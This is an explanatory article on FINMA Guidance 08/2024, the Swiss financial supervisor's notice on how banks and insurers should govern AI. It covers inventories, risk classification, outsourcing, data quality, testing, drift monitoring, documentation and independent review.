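# FINMA Guidance 08/2024: how Switzerland's financial supervisor expects firms to govern AI

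## What FINMA published and what legal force it has

FINMA Guidance 08/2024 is a seven-page notice on how Swiss financial firms govern artificial intelligence (AI) and manage its risks. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), which licenses and supervises banks, insurers, fund managers and market infrastructures, published it on 18 December 2024 under the title *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence*. The guidance describes weaknesses FINMA found at firms that use AI and the controls it looked for. It creates no new duties. Switzerland has no AI statute, and FINMA holds that general financial market law already covers the risks.

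### FINMA and how it supervises

FINMA is a public-law institution based in Bern. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority* (2007), usually called the Financial Market Supervision Act, requires it to protect creditors, investors and insured persons and to keep the financial market working properly. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the use of artificial intelligence in supervision* (October 2025) states that in 2024 FINMA was responsible for about 30,000 financial institutions and products, with an average of 695 staff and a budget of CHF 154 million. FINMA's *Annual Report 2025* gives a lower figure of about 20,000 and notes that FINMA does not supervise all of them directly. For example, separate supervisory organisations handle the day-to-day supervision of portfolio managers and trustees.

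FINMA monitors supervised institutions, meaning the firms it licenses or oversees, largely through conversations and inspections. In *Risk Monitor 2023*, its yearly report on the main dangers to the Swiss financial market, FINMA lists regular supervisory discussions, on-site reviews and stress tests among its important instruments. It also relies on licensed private audit firms, which the institutions appoint and pay and which report their findings to FINMA. Auditors who find a breach set the institution a deadline to correct it, and if the breach is serious, they notify FINMA immediately.

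FINMA made 113 on-site inspections in 2025, primarily at large banks, and focused on money laundering, mortgage lending and cyber risks. It reported 43 inspections at insurance companies. At that rate, FINMA will not inspect most supervised institutions on site in a given year, on any subject, including AI. It wants to do more inspections itself and rely less on outside auditors.

The Audit Office examined FINMA's own use of AI, which was at an early stage. Most of the systems FINMA had developed were prototypes, and it did not yet systematically evaluate the ones in use for transparency, reliability or non-discrimination. FINMA wants firms to check their own systems for much the same qualities. The finding is a little awkward for FINMA, though it concerns its internal tools and not how well it supervises banks and insurers.

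### Laws, ordinances, circulars and guidance

Guidance is the lowest of several layers of Swiss financial regulation. FINMA explains the ranking in an overview of its legal basis and in *Principle-based regulation*.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Parliament | Binds firms and FINMA |
| Federal Council ordinance | The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government | Binding; fills in the law |
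| FINMA ordinance | FINMA, where a law authorises it | Binding; mostly technical detail |
| Circular | FINMA, after a consultation | No new duties for firms, but binds FINMA |
| Guidance | FINMA, at short notice if necessary | No legal effect of its own |

Neither a circular nor a guidance creates duties, but a firm can rely more on a circular. In a circular, FINMA sets out how it interprets the law, and the principle of legitimate expectations then holds FINMA to that interpretation, so a bank can plan around it. Guidance gives no comparable assurance, so a firm that copied every control in the guidance's seven pages could not claim on that basis alone to have met its legal duties.

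On its page about guidance, FINMA writes that such texts do "not have legal impact", and it says elsewhere that it checks them rigorously to keep out regulatory elements. Yet it writes that guidance "can also set out expectations". These statements are consistent only if an expectation is FINMA's view of what an existing duty requires, which is how FINMA presents its expectations on AI.

### The existing duties

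According to FINMA, the "technology-neutral, principle-based" requirements for governance and risk management cover the risks of AI. A technology-neutral rule applies to an activity or a risk whatever tool the firm uses. A bank that has to control the risk of bad lending decisions has to do so whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes them. A principle-based rule sets the required result and leaves the firm considerable choice in how to achieve it.

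For banks, the main provisions are Articles 3(2)(a) and 3f of the Banking Act and Articles 12 and 14e of the Banking Ordinance, which cover organisation, the segregation of duties, risk management and internal controls. Article 9 of the Financial Institutions Act sets organisational duties for securities firms and other institutions under that act, while insurers have their own Insurance Supervision Act. A May 2026 legal article on Mondaq also describes the guidance as explaining how FINMA expects firms to meet their existing duties when they use AI, without adding new ones.

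FINMA set out its reading of the banking rules in Circular 2023/1, *Operational risks and resilience* (2022), in force since 1 January 2024. The circular defines operational risk as the risk of financial loss from inadequate or failed internal processes or systems, from people's inappropriate actions or mistakes, or from external events. This includes losses from legal and compliance risks but excludes strategic risk. The board of directors approves the principles for managing operational risks and decides at least once a year how much operational risk the bank will tolerate. The executive board must ensure that the bank identifies, assesses, limits and monitors these risks. The bank must also keep an inventory of them and assess them again before any major change to its products, activities, processes or systems.

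That last requirement is general, but it can apply to AI. A bank that replaces its transaction monitoring with a machine-learning model has, on any natural reading, made a major change to a process, so it must carry out an assessment under the circular even without Guidance 08/2024. The circular covers banks, securities firms and financial groups, but not insurers, to whom FINMA also addressed the guidance.

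Demands also vary with the firm, under the principle of proportionality. In the circular, they depend on size, complexity, structure and risk profile. FINMA exempts smaller banks, those in its categories 4 and 5, from many of the circular's paragraphs, including one on how new technology affects IT risks. In the guidance, FINMA also considers how likely the AI's risks are to materialise and how material the application is, meaning how much it matters to the institution, its clients and its legal compliance. A small insurer with one consequential pricing model may therefore have more to do than its size would suggest.

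FINMA's leadership has kept responsibility with the firms. Marlene Amstad, who chairs FINMA's board of directors, told a newspaper in August 2026 that banks must always keep their operational risks under control, particularly those linked to outside providers (Swissinfo, *Swiss financial regulator warns over rising cyber attacks and AI risks*, 2026).

### What FINMA can do about a breach

Ignoring the guidance is not in itself an offence. FINMA has to show a problem under the law on which the guidance is based. Short of formal proceedings, it can then direct a firm to fix a weakness or require a bank to hold more capital.

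The stronger measures are in the Financial Market Supervision Act. Where a firm violates the law, FINMA must see that it returns to compliance, and it can appoint an investigating agent at the firm's expense. For serious violations it may:

- issue a ruling that declares the violation;
- bar the person responsible from management positions at supervised institutions for up to five years;
- publish its final ruling, with names;
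- confiscate the profit from the violation;
- revoke the firm's licence.

FINMA states on its law enforcement page that it "has no authority to impose fines" and does not conduct criminal proceedings. If it suspects a criminal offence, it files a complaint with the authorities responsible.

This may change, because the Swiss Federal Council proposed on 12 August 2026 to let FINMA fine non-compliant institutions, charge periodic penalties for late compliance and intervene earlier (*Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). The proposal grew out of the Credit Suisse crisis and is not specific to AI, but a power to fine would also apply to AI governance failures that break supervisory law. FINMA (2026) welcomed the drafts. The consultation ran until 19 November 2026, and Parliament would still have to pass the amendments.

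Firms can appeal FINMA's rulings to the Federal Administrative Court and then the Federal Supreme Court, and they sometimes win. Homburger's *FINMA Measures Against Bank Set Aside* (2026) describes a judgment of 16 June 2026 in a money-laundering case. The court set aside a confiscation of profits and other substantive measures because FINMA had not sufficiently shown a material breach of supervisory law, or that the remedies were necessary and proportionate. Homburger represented the bank, so this is the winning side's account. The judgment suggests that in a case about AI, FINMA could cite the lack of a control described in the guidance as evidence of poor risk management, but would have to connect it to a breach of a legal provision.

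### From the 2023 Risk Monitor to the guidance

FINMA first set out its expectations for AI in November 2023, when it listed four in the *Risk Monitor*. Firms must define clear roles and responsibilities, and cannot delegate responsibility for decisions to AI or to third parties. They must ensure that results are sufficiently accurate, robust and reliable. Results must be explainable and the use of AI transparent, to a degree that depends on the recipient and the process. Finally, firms must avoid unjustified discrimination, which can arise when a model has too little data about some group of people.

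FINMA began inspections almost immediately. From the fourth quarter of 2023, it visited and questioned institutions that used AI extensively or in areas relevant to supervision, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its annual report for 2023. The guidance of December 2024 reports the findings.

The guidance groups its findings under seven headings rather than the four expectations: governance; inventory and risk classification; data quality; tests and ongoing monitoring; documentation; explainability; and independent review. Much of the earlier content remains, though some of it has changed form. Discrimination has no heading of its own, and bias appears as one of several defects to look for in data and models. The guidance also has no passage on telling customers that a firm is using AI, although FINMA was concerned in 2023 that customers cannot judge the risks if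 nobody tells them.

FINMA places the risks of AI mainly among operational risks. It singles out model risks, and gives lack of robustness, lack of correctness, bias and lack of explainability as examples without defining the term. In plain words, model risk is the risk of loss or harm because a model is wrong, unstable, biased or not understood. The other risks on FINMA's list are:

- IT and cyber risks;
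- growing dependence on a concentrated group of suppliers of hardware, models and cloud services;
- legal and reputational risks;
- difficulty in saying who is responsible, when systems act autonomously and several departments share an application.

In its press release on the guidance, FINMA (2024) also mentioned data security, quality and availability, and reported that most institutions were still in the early stages of development.

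### "Observed" and "assessed whether"

In its findings, FINMA observed weaknesses and then assessed whether firms had controls to address them. Under data quality, for example, it observed that some institutions had no requirements or controls for the data in their AI applications, and it assessed whether institutions had written such requirements into their internal rules. FINMA presents these controls as examples. The only general expectation it states outright, in the introduction, is that institutions that use AI should actively consider how it affects their risk profile and adjust their governance, risk management and controls accordingly.

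Lawyers' summaries tend to miss this. Goldblum's *FINMA AI Guidance* (2026) correctly calls the text non-binding, but then lists risks that institutions "must actively manage". CDBF's *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary from a Swiss banking-law site, says firms "must" define responsibilities, set requirements for data and put tests in place for outsourced functions. This is reasonable practical advice, since a firm without these controls can expect questions from its supervisor, and FINMA did write "must" in 2023. But it misdescribes the 2024 text, in which FINMA attached conditions to many of its checks. FINMA looked for a full AI governance framework at institutions "with many or significant applications", and for detailed documentation and independent review where an application was material. Using "must" without these conditions wrongly implies that every firm has these duties for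 every application.

The findings also give little indication of how common these weaknesses are. FINMA writes that "some" institutions had a weakness, or that "only a few" had a control, without giving a count. It does not disclose how many institutions it reviewed or how the weaknesses divided between banks and insurers. FINMA inspected heavier or more sensitive users of AI, so even exact counts would not describe the whole market. The guidance is still good evidence that the weaknesses exist and that FINMA looks for them.

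### The survey of 2024–25

Between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025, FINMA surveyed around 400 licensed institutions about AI (FINMA, 2025). They were banks and securities firms, insurers and insurance intermediaries, fund management companies, managers of collective assets, and market infrastructures. About half used AI or had first applications in development, and another quarter planned to use it within three years. Of the 187 users, 100 were banks and securities firms, 75 came from the insurance sector and 12 were other institutions. AI was more common among insurers than among banks, but firms' plans suggested that the gap would close in about two years.

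On average, respondents had around five applications in use and nine in development, so they expected to have far more AI to govern soon. Of those using AI, 91% used generative AI, which produces text or images and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most institutions used outside providers at least in part, and smaller ones often relied on them entirely. FINMA concluded that dependence on large technology companies was rising.

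Around half of the institutions had an explicit AI strategy. Many focused on data protection, IT and cyber security, data management and enterprise risk management when applying their existing governance frameworks to AI. They gave the highest priority to data quality, data protection and explainability. This partly matches the guidance, in which FINMA observed that institutions concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to model risks.

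These are all firms' own answers, and the guidance gives reasons to doubt some of them. FINMA had found institutions that defined AI narrowly, struggled to keep complete inventories, or could not tell whether software they had bought contained AI. A firm with those problems will undercount its applications in a questionnaire, probably without knowing it. Having a strategy also doesn't show that anyone tests the models or acts on the results. Establishing that requires an inspection. FINMA published the guidance about halfway through the survey period, so the answers cannot show whether firms changed anything because of it.

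## Governance, AI inventories, risk classification and outsourcing

To control its AI, an institution has to identify the AI applications it uses, decide which ones matter and make someone responsible for each of them. FINMA covers these steps in the guidance's parts on governance and on inventory and risk classification, which together fill about a page. The guidance has no separate heading for outsourcing, in which an outside provider performs a function that the institution remains responsible for. FINMA covers controls for outsourcing in one sentence under governance, although most institutions that use AI rely on outside providers for at least some of it.

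### Governance

FINMA (2024) observed that firms prioritize data protection over model risk, which is a problem because a bank can protect data well and still have a poor model. It may hold every applicant's data lawfully and securely but use a lending model that misjudges the self-employed, or whose results change sharply after a trivial change in the input. A privacy review is unlikely to uncover either fault, because the reviewers don't check whether the predictions are right.

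FINMA also found that AI development was often decentralised. When claims, marketing and trading teams each build their own tools, it is hard to apply consistent standards, cover all the relevant risks and give responsibility to people with suitable skills and experience. Institutions sometimes did not know whether software they had bought contained AI, which data and methods it used, or whether anyone had examined it carefully enough.

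The framework that FINMA looked for at institutions with many or significant applications has these elements:

- a central inventory that gives each application a risk class and sets measures to match;
- defined responsibilities for developing, implementing, monitoring and using AI;
- requirements for testing models, with system controls to support them;
- documentation standards;
- broad training.

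A firm can have all of this without moving its developers into one department. A claims team, for example, can keep building its own models as long as it follows the common rules and reports what it builds.

FINMA does not specify whether responsibility should lie with a person or a committee. *Part 22* (2024), a commentary by the Swiss law firm VISCHER on FINMA's four expectations of 2023, prefers individuals and places responsibility in the department that would normally make the decision. If a bank uses AI to choose investments, someone from the investment side has to answer for the whole process and cannot blame the IT department or the supplier if the software is defective. The preference for individuals seems sound, since a committee can approve a model without any of its members feeling obliged to check the error rates afterwards.

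VISCHER also points out that FINMA did not ask for humans to make every decision. On this reading, software may stop a suspicious payment by itself if a person with authority over such decisions controls how the bank uses it. The 2024 guidance is compatible with that view, because FINMA lists autonomy as a factor that can make harm more likely but does not prohibit it.

Directors and executives also need training, because a board can hardly set the bank's tolerance for AI risks that its members cannot describe. According to VISCHER, many companies had introduced their staff to tools such as ChatGPT but had often neglected to train directors and executives on AI risks. VISCHER sells management training, so it has an interest in finding this gap.

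Smaller firms can manage with less formal governance. Grant Thornton's *AI adoption accelerates among small and mid-sized Financial Institutions* argues that purely informal oversight becomes less adequate as a firm integrates AI more closely into its decisions. A portfolio manager with ten employees and one translation tool may need only a page of rules. If the same firm lets software propose trades, it needs to name someone responsible for the software and keep some record of how well the proposals turn out.

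### Finding the AI

FINMA says a complete inventory is hard to keep because people develop and use AI throughout the organisation. Generative AI made this harder by giving everyone access to AI applications. An analyst who pastes a client's letter into a public chatbot creates no purchase order or IT project, so whoever keeps the inventory may never learn of it. The analyst may also have breached a duty of confidentiality, a risk that Grant Thornton lists separately.

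Other gaps arose because some institutions defined AI narrowly to focus on risks they assumed were larger or new. A bank that counts only generative AI, for example, would include its chatbot in the inventory but leave out the statistical model that has set credit limits for ten years, even though mistakes in that model could cost the bank and its clients far more.

FINMA therefore assessed whether the definition was broad enough. It reasons that traditional applications can present similar risks, which fits the approach it calls "same business, same risks, same rules" in its 2025 annual report.

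FINMA cites as a model the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for an explicit or implicit objective, infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment, so a system that is fixed at release can still qualify.

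The OECD's definition of AI covers machine learning and also knowledge-based systems, in which people write down facts and rules and the software draws conclusions from them. Four months before the guidance, VISCHER described AI more narrowly, as a system that produces at least some of its output on the basis of training. Neither definition covers a spreadsheet that adds up a column. The OECD's can cover an older fraud detection system with handwritten rules, which a bank that adopted VISCHER's description could leave out.

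A definition this broad will bring a lot of harmless software into the inventory. This is manageable because FINMA does not regard AI as high-risk in itself. The risk depends on how complex, adaptive and autonomous an application is, where the institution uses it and how far it is integrated into processes. A spelling checker, for example, may need only one line in the inventory.

FINMA checked whether AI inventories existed and were complete, and whether the institution had classified the applications by risk. It does not prescribe what an entry must contain, but firms could adapt the inventory of outsourced functions that FINMA's *Circular 2018/3 Outsourcing* (2017) requires them to keep up to date. Each entry in that inventory describes the function and names the provider, any subcontractors, the recipient and the person responsible within the company. For AI, a firm would have to add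 the risk class and would probably also want to include the model's version and main data sources.

An institution can never quite prove that its AI inventory is complete, and an inspector needs to find only one missing tool to show that it has gaps. The institution can still show that it has a credible way of looking for AI. For example, it might ask about AI in every software purchase, require suppliers to announce updates that add AI features, and check network records for visits to public chatbots.

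### Ranking the applications

Not all the institutions had consistent criteria for picking out the applications that need special attention. FINMA leaves the criteria to them, but offers two sets of possible factors, and describes neither as exhaustive. For materiality, the factors are:

- the application's significance for compliance with financial market law;
- its financial impact on the company;
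- legal and reputational risks;
- the product's relevance to the company;
- the number of clients or investors affected;
- whether they are retail or institutional;
- the product's importance to them;
- the consequences of an error or failure.

For the probability that a risk materialises, they are:

- complexity, including how explainable and predictable the application is;
- the type and amount of data, for example unstructured or personal data, and whether the data are sound and appropriate;
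- unsuitable processes for development or monitoring;
- the degree of autonomy and of integration into processes;
- the pace of change, for example where the firm recalibrates a model at short intervals;
- links between several models;
- the potential for attacks or failures, which outsourcing can increase.

FINMA adds that risks tend to be higher when an institution uses AI to comply with supervisory law or perform critical functions, or when the results strongly affect customers or employees.

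The guidance sets no weights, number of classes or formula for combining materiality with probability. Two banks can therefore correctly rank the same product differently, because it may be marginal at one and the main business of the other. This freedom also gives firms an incentive to rank products low, since a low ranking spares them much of the work on documentation and independent review. As one safeguard, FINMA considered whether institutions had justified and reviewed the risk category they chose.

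Most of the factors describe the application or its use, but the one about unsuitable processes describes how well the firm manages the application. If a bank puts a model in a low risk class because its monitoring is good, and then cuts back the monitoring because the class is low, the low class is no longer justified. It is safer to classify an application first as if it had no controls, and to record separately how far the controls reduce the risk.

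### An example with three applications

A mid-sized bank might have a tool that summarises meetings, a money-laundering monitor bought from a supplier and a credit-scoring model that its own staff built. The ranking below applies FINMA's factors to these three systems as an illustration. FINMA provides no scoring formula, and the judgements are open to argument.

| Application | Materiality | Probability of harm | Illustrative class |
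|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-summary tool, bought in | Low: internal use, and participants can correct mistakes | Medium: complex model, unstructured data, outside provider | Low |
| Money-laundering monitor, bought in | High: serves a legal duty and covers all clients | High: partly unknown data and methods, deep integration, criminals who try to evade it | Very high |
| Credit-scoring model, built in-house | High: affects loan losses and clients' access to credit | Medium: known data and method, but past lending may be a poor guide | High |

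The meeting tool is probably the most technically complex of the three, but it ranks lowest for risk because the people who attended can correct the minutes if it invents a decision. Suitable measures would be a rule about which meetings staff may record, a check on where the provider stores the recordings, and some training. The tool would need a higher risk class if advisers began to use it in client meetings and filed its summaries as the record of their advice. The software would be the same, but a mistake could then affect a client's investments and the bank's evidence in a dispute.

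The money-laundering monitor ranks highest because both sets of factors raise its risk. If it misses suspicious payments, the bank may breach a legal duty, and if it raises too many false alarms, it delays honest clients' money and overloads the staff who investigate them. The bank also knows less about this application than about a model of its own. Under VISCHER's advice, the owner should come from compliance, even if the IT department runs the system.

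The credit-scoring model is about as material as the monitor. It ranks slightly lower here because the bank chose the data and the method and can examine both, although staff still have to test the model thoroughly and get it independently reviewed. Putting both in the top class would also be consistent with the guidance. There would be a strong case for doing so if the model rejected applicants without human involvement, or if the developers had left and nobody understood their code. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lists high-risk uses, so a firm there starts from that list.

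### What the outsourcing rules add

When an institution had outsourced, FINMA assessed whether it had introduced additional tests and controls, set out responsibilities and liability in the contract, and made sure that the provider had the necessary skills and experience. A liability clause may help a company recover its losses from the supplier, but under the circular the company remains accountable to FINMA as if it performed the outsourced function itself.

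The circular has been in force since April 2018 and covers banks, securities firms, insurers, fund management companies and managers of collective assets. It applies only when a company mandates a provider to perform all or part of a significant function independently and on an ongoing basis. A function is significant if it has a material effect on compliance with the aims and rules of supervisory law. A money-laundering monitor that the supplier operates for the bank very likely meets this test, while the meeting tool probably doesn't. A model that the bank buys and runs on its own servers may also fall outside the circular, because the provider does not perform the function. The guidance is broader and covers both internal and external AI applications.

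Before signing an outsourcing contract, a firm has to specify the service and analyse its risks and opportunities. It reviews the provider's professional capabilities, finances and staff, and considers the concentration risk of giving several functions to the same provider. It must also ensure that it can take the function back or move it to another provider in an orderly way. For an AI service, this could mean keeping the firm's own data and past results in a form that another provider could use.

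The outsourcing contract must divide responsibilities and give the firm rights of instruction and control. If the outsourced function affects security, the contract must also set security requirements. The firm, its auditors and FINMA must all have the right to inspect and audit all information about the function, at any time and without restriction. If the function goes abroad, which is common for cloud-based AI, the firm must guarantee that all three can enforce these rights there.

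The provider must also notify the firm early, before it adds or changes a subcontractor for an essential function, so that the firm can end the arrangement in good time. This matters for AI because many suppliers build their products on another company's language model. The clause does not clearly cover a new version of the same subcontractor's model, which might behave quite differently, so a careful bank would ask for notice of that too.

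Once the service is running, the firm includes it in its internal control system, appoints a process owner to oversee the provider and monitors performance continuously. The firm and the provider also need a plan for continuing the function in an emergency. Some small banks may rely on regular reports from an independent audit firm for much of the monitoring, and do not have to ensure that they could take the function back in-house.

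A firm cannot outsource strategic decisions or decisions to begin or end a business relationship. The supplier of the money-laundering monitor may therefore flag a client, but the bank has to decide whether to close the account. It is less clear whether the bank may set the rules itself and let the supplier's software close accounts automatically. FINMA does not address this in the circular, which it wrote before generative AI was in wide use. VISCHER's view of automated decisions suggests that this arrangement could be acceptable if someone at the bank has real control over the rules and the results. A bank could avoid the question by having an employee confirm each closure.

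### A provider that will not disclose its data or methods

If the monitor's supplier refuses to reveal how the model works or which data it learned from, calling both trade secrets, FINMA's guidance does not forbid the purchase. But the less an institution knows about the system or its data, the more important FINMA considers it to assess whether the application serves its purpose. This assessment also matters more for applications that are more essential or more complex. The institution should carry it out before putting the application into use, after changes and on an ongoing basis, and should consider a fallback in case the AI stops meeting its objectives.

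This is enough for the meeting tool. The bank can compare some summaries with recordings, restrict what staff may upload, and stop using the tool if it performs badly.

The bank can do part of the same work for the monitor. It can test the software on old transactions that its investigators have already assessed, add made-up suspicious payments, and run the new system alongside the old one for some months. These tests show how often the monitor succeeds on the cases the bank thought of, but it could still miss a laundering method that nobody included. The bank would also still struggle to explain to an auditor why the monitor ignored a particular payment.

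If the arrangement counts as outsourcing under the circular, the contract must include audit rights, and good test results do not replace them. A supplier therefore cannot refuse all access. It is less clear whether "all information relating to the outsourced function" includes training data and the inner workings of a model. The wording is broad enough to include them, but a supplier could argue that the outsourced function is the monitoring of this bank's payments and that the model's development is separate.

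One possible compromise is for the supplier's own external auditors to do the audit work, which FINMA allows if they are adequately qualified. The supplier could open its records to them under a duty of confidentiality, and they would report to the bank. FINMA, the bank's internal auditors and its audit firm could obtain the report on request. If the supplier rejects this too, the bank should look for another supplier. Otherwise, it would be responsible for a legal duty while depending on a system that neither it nor FINMA could examine.

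A supplier may be unable to explain its model even if it is willing to. VISCHER notes that with some advanced methods, including large language models, nobody can say exactly why a given result came out as it did. A contract clause cannot change that. The supplier can still disclose where the data came from, how it tested the model and where the model is known to fail, and a bank can reasonably insist on this. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get this information from a large technology company, and the FINMA guidance offers no solution to that problem.

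### Attacks and failures at service providers

Dependence on providers also gives attackers another way to reach an institution. According to FINMA (2026), nearly half of the cyberattacks that supervised institutions reported in 2025 targeted service providers and outsourcing partners, with direct consequences for the institutions. The share in 2024 was about 30%, according to FINMA's *Cyber risks and outsourcing (2024)*. These figures cover all kinds of providers, and FINMA does not say how many supplied AI. They are still a reason for a bank to take the outsourcing factor seriously when it ranks an externally hosted AI application. FINMA (2025) called for stronger controls over the outsourcing of critical functions.

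An outage not caused by an attack could be just as disruptive. In its annual report for 2025, FINMA found that more institutions were placing a significant part of their infrastructure with one of the major public cloud providers, so an interruption at one provider could affect several of them at once. Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026) reports that FINMA extended this warning to shared AI services in December 2026. A bank can prepare a fallback for such an outage, but it can do little about so many institutions relying on the same providers.

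FINMA can also inspect service providers directly. It found through such inspections that the security terms in contracts did not always reflect current supervisory requirements, and that some institutions had missed shortcomings at their providers because they lacked suitable controls. At some fund management companies and managers of collective assets, the inventory of outsourced functions was incomplete or internal instructions did not clearly define central responsibilities. These findings concern outsourcing in general, but they closely resemble the weaknesses FINMA had seen in AI governance, and a firm that cannot list its providers will have trouble listing the AI they supply. FINMA planned to make outsourcing and cyber risks a focus of its on-site inspections in 2026.

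## Data quality, testing, explainability and independent review

The mid-sized bank in the earlier example built its own credit-scoring model, so its staff can examine every stage, from the training data to daily loan decisions. Because the model is a material application, all of FINMA's checks are relevant to it.

### Training data

The bank trains the model on its past loans. Each record holds what the bank knew about a borrower at the time, such as income, debts and type of employment, and whether the borrower repaid. Software then finds the combination of facts that best predicts default, so errors in the records can pass into the model. FINMA considers data quality often more important than the choice of model, yet some institutions had no requirements or controls for it.

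Data can be incorrect, inconsistent, incomplete, unrepresentative or outdated, and a bank's credit records can be all of these at once. One branch may have recorded monthly income and another annual income. Loans made when interest rates were very low include few borrowers who had to cope with rising payments. The hardest gap to fill is the missing repayment data for applicants the bank turned down, because it never found out whether they would have repaid. The developers have to train the model on people whom loan officers approved, but the bank then uses it on everyone who applies.

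Historical bias can enter through the choice of what to predict. A model trained to imitate loan officers' past decisions will reproduce any prejudice in them. Training it on repayment is better, but if the officers rejected nearly everyone from some group, the repayment records will include too few of its members to predict how others in the group would repay. Removing nationality from the data doesn't solve the problem either, since a postcode or an employer can correlate with it.

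FINMA also notes that institutions increasingly analyse unstructured data such as texts and images, whose quality is harder to assess. Checking whether a thousand letters from applicants are representative, for example, is not as simple as catching a negative income in a table.

If the bank had bought the model, it might know nothing about the training data. A model trained on German borrowers might work poorly for Swiss ones. FINMA also sees a risk that institutions unknowingly rely on deliberately manipulated data. For example, someone could plant records that lead a model to give good scores to a certain kind of false application.

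FINMA assessed whether institutions' internal rules ensured the completeness, correctness, integrity and availability of data, and secure access to them. Someone at the bank might compare the loan records with the accounts, restrict who can change them and check that developers can still get the same data when they retrain the model. This check is narrower than FINMA's own list of defects, because every record can be complete and correct while the data as a whole are unrepresentative. FINMA covers bias and appropriateness under tests and documentation, so a bank that based its data rules on this passage alone would leave them out.

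### Tests before the model goes live

At some institutions, FINMA observed weaknesses in the choice of performance indicators and tests. It assessed whether institutions had defined the indicators in advance.

Choosing the performance measure before testing matters because developers who choose it after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look good. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 borrowers default. A model that approves everybody is right in 97% of cases but detects no defaults. The bank could instead decide before testing that the model must detect 60% of the defaults in the test data while rejecting no more than 10% of the borrowers who repaid.

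FINMA also assessed whether experts in the area of application had provided questions and set expectations in advance. For example, loan officers might write up fifty difficult cases, such as a dentist who borrows heavily to open a practice, and record their own answers before they see the model's.

FINMA looked for tests of accuracy, robustness, stability and, if necessary, bias. It names several types of test but doesn't prescribe any. The table gives examples of these tests for the credit model.

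| Test | What the bank could do | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | Score past loans and compare the predictions with what happened | Whether the model would have worked |
| Out-of-sample testing | Use loans that the developers kept out of the training data | Whether the model only fits the cases it was trained on |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change an applicant's income by CHF 100 | Whether trivial changes swing the score |
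| Stress testing | Enter much higher interest costs for all applicants | How the model behaves in extreme conditions |
| Adversarial testing | Enter false or contradictory information | Whether bad input can earn a good score |
| Benchmarking | Compare the model with a simple points-based scorecard | Whether the added complexity improves the results |

Benchmarking takes little effort and can prevent many problems later. If a neural network detects 62% of defaults and a scorecard detects 60%, the bank may well prefer the scorecard because its staff can explain it. Backtesting and out-of-sample testing use past loans, so they also lack results for rejected applicants, and more data of the same kind won't fix this.

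FINMA leaves institutions to choose which measure of fairness to use when testing for bias. Suppose a bank uses an imperfect credit score, and a given score means the same risk of default in two groups. If the groups' overall default rates differ, the bank will generally reject different shares of their reliable borrowers. It can make scores mean the same risk in both groups or equalise the rates of wrongful rejection, but usually not both. The bank should decide which it wants before testing, and record why.

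### Monitoring and data drift

Once the model is in use, FINMA looks for thresholds or other ways of checking that the outputs remain correct. It suggests sampling, backtesting, predefined test cases and benchmarking. A borrower approved for a loan today may not default for two years, so the bank also needs earlier signs of trouble.

One such sign is data drift, a change in input data that can make a model unreliable after deployment. FINMA assessed whether institutions monitor for it but names no measure and sets no threshold. Credit-risk teams often use the population stability index, an industry measure. They sort applicants into groups and compare each group's share in the training data (expected) with its share now (actual):

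PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose the bank sorts its applicants by type of employment.

| Applicants | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Temporary employees | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

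The total is about 0.10. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution can be negative, and a fall in one group cannot cancel out a rise in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher means a major shift. This bank's total is at the first boundary, so it would be sensible to check how well the model scores self-employed applicants, who made up only a fifth of the training data.

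The index can rise without the model getting worse, for instance if more applications come from people whom the model judges accurately. It can also stay at zero while the model gets worse, for instance if the same kinds of people apply but higher interest rates make more of them default. With only 20 applications a month and these three groups, chance alone would push the index to 0.10 or more in over a third of months, so a small bank would do better to pool several months.

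FINMA treats the analysis of staff overrides as part of monitoring, since cases in which users ignored or changed the output can point to weaknesses. If loan officers keep approving self-employed applicants whom the model rejected, the model may be misjudging them. The officers may also be wrong, but the bank will eventually learn which of these loans are repaid, which gives it some of the information on rejected applicants that its training data lacked. An absence of overrides could mean that the model is excellent, but it could also mean that the officers have stopped reading the files.

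Institutions should also consider in advance how to recognise and handle exceptions. An applicant with income in three currencies, for example, could go directly to a loan officer. As a fallback for the whole model, the bank could keep its old scorecard working and retain some staff who know how to use it.

### Documentation

FINMA found that some institutions had no central requirements for documentation, and that some of the existing documents were not detailed enough or not written for the people who needed them. For material applications, it assessed whether the documentation addressed:

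- the purpose of the application;
- the selection and preparation of data, including sources and quality checks;
- the choice of model, with its assumptions and limitations;
- performance measures, tests and controls;
- fallback solutions.

FINMA also considered how the institution ensures that the application is robust, reliable and traceable. The file on a credit model should allow a new developer to rebuild it without the original developer's help. A director needs something shorter, perhaps two pages on what the model decides, how often it is wrong and when the bank would switch it off. The model's limitations are probably the most useful part for both readers. If the file records that the developers had little data on applicants under 25, a manager who wants to launch a student loan will know that the model needs more work first.

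### Independent review

Some institutions did not clearly separate the development of AI applications from their independent review, and FINMA observed only a few that had qualified people review the entire development process. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether reviewers gave an objective, informed and unbiased opinion on whether the process was appropriate and reliable for that application, and whether developers took the results into account.

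Developers should not be the only judges of their model, even if they are honest and skilled. They test for the failures they have thought of, and they usually have a deadline. Suppose a bank builds a model to assess loan applicants, and the training data include the number of payment reminders sent to each borrower. The model does extremely well in tests because this number is a strong predictor of default. But the bank sends reminders only after it has made a loan, so the number does not exist when somebody applies. A developer pleased with the results may not question them, but a reviewer who asks when the bank recorded each item will find the mistake quickly.

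FINMA does not require reviewers to come from outside the institution. A bank with two data scientists could have one review the other's work, though they may find it hard to be frank with each other. For an important model, it might be worth paying an outside specialist.

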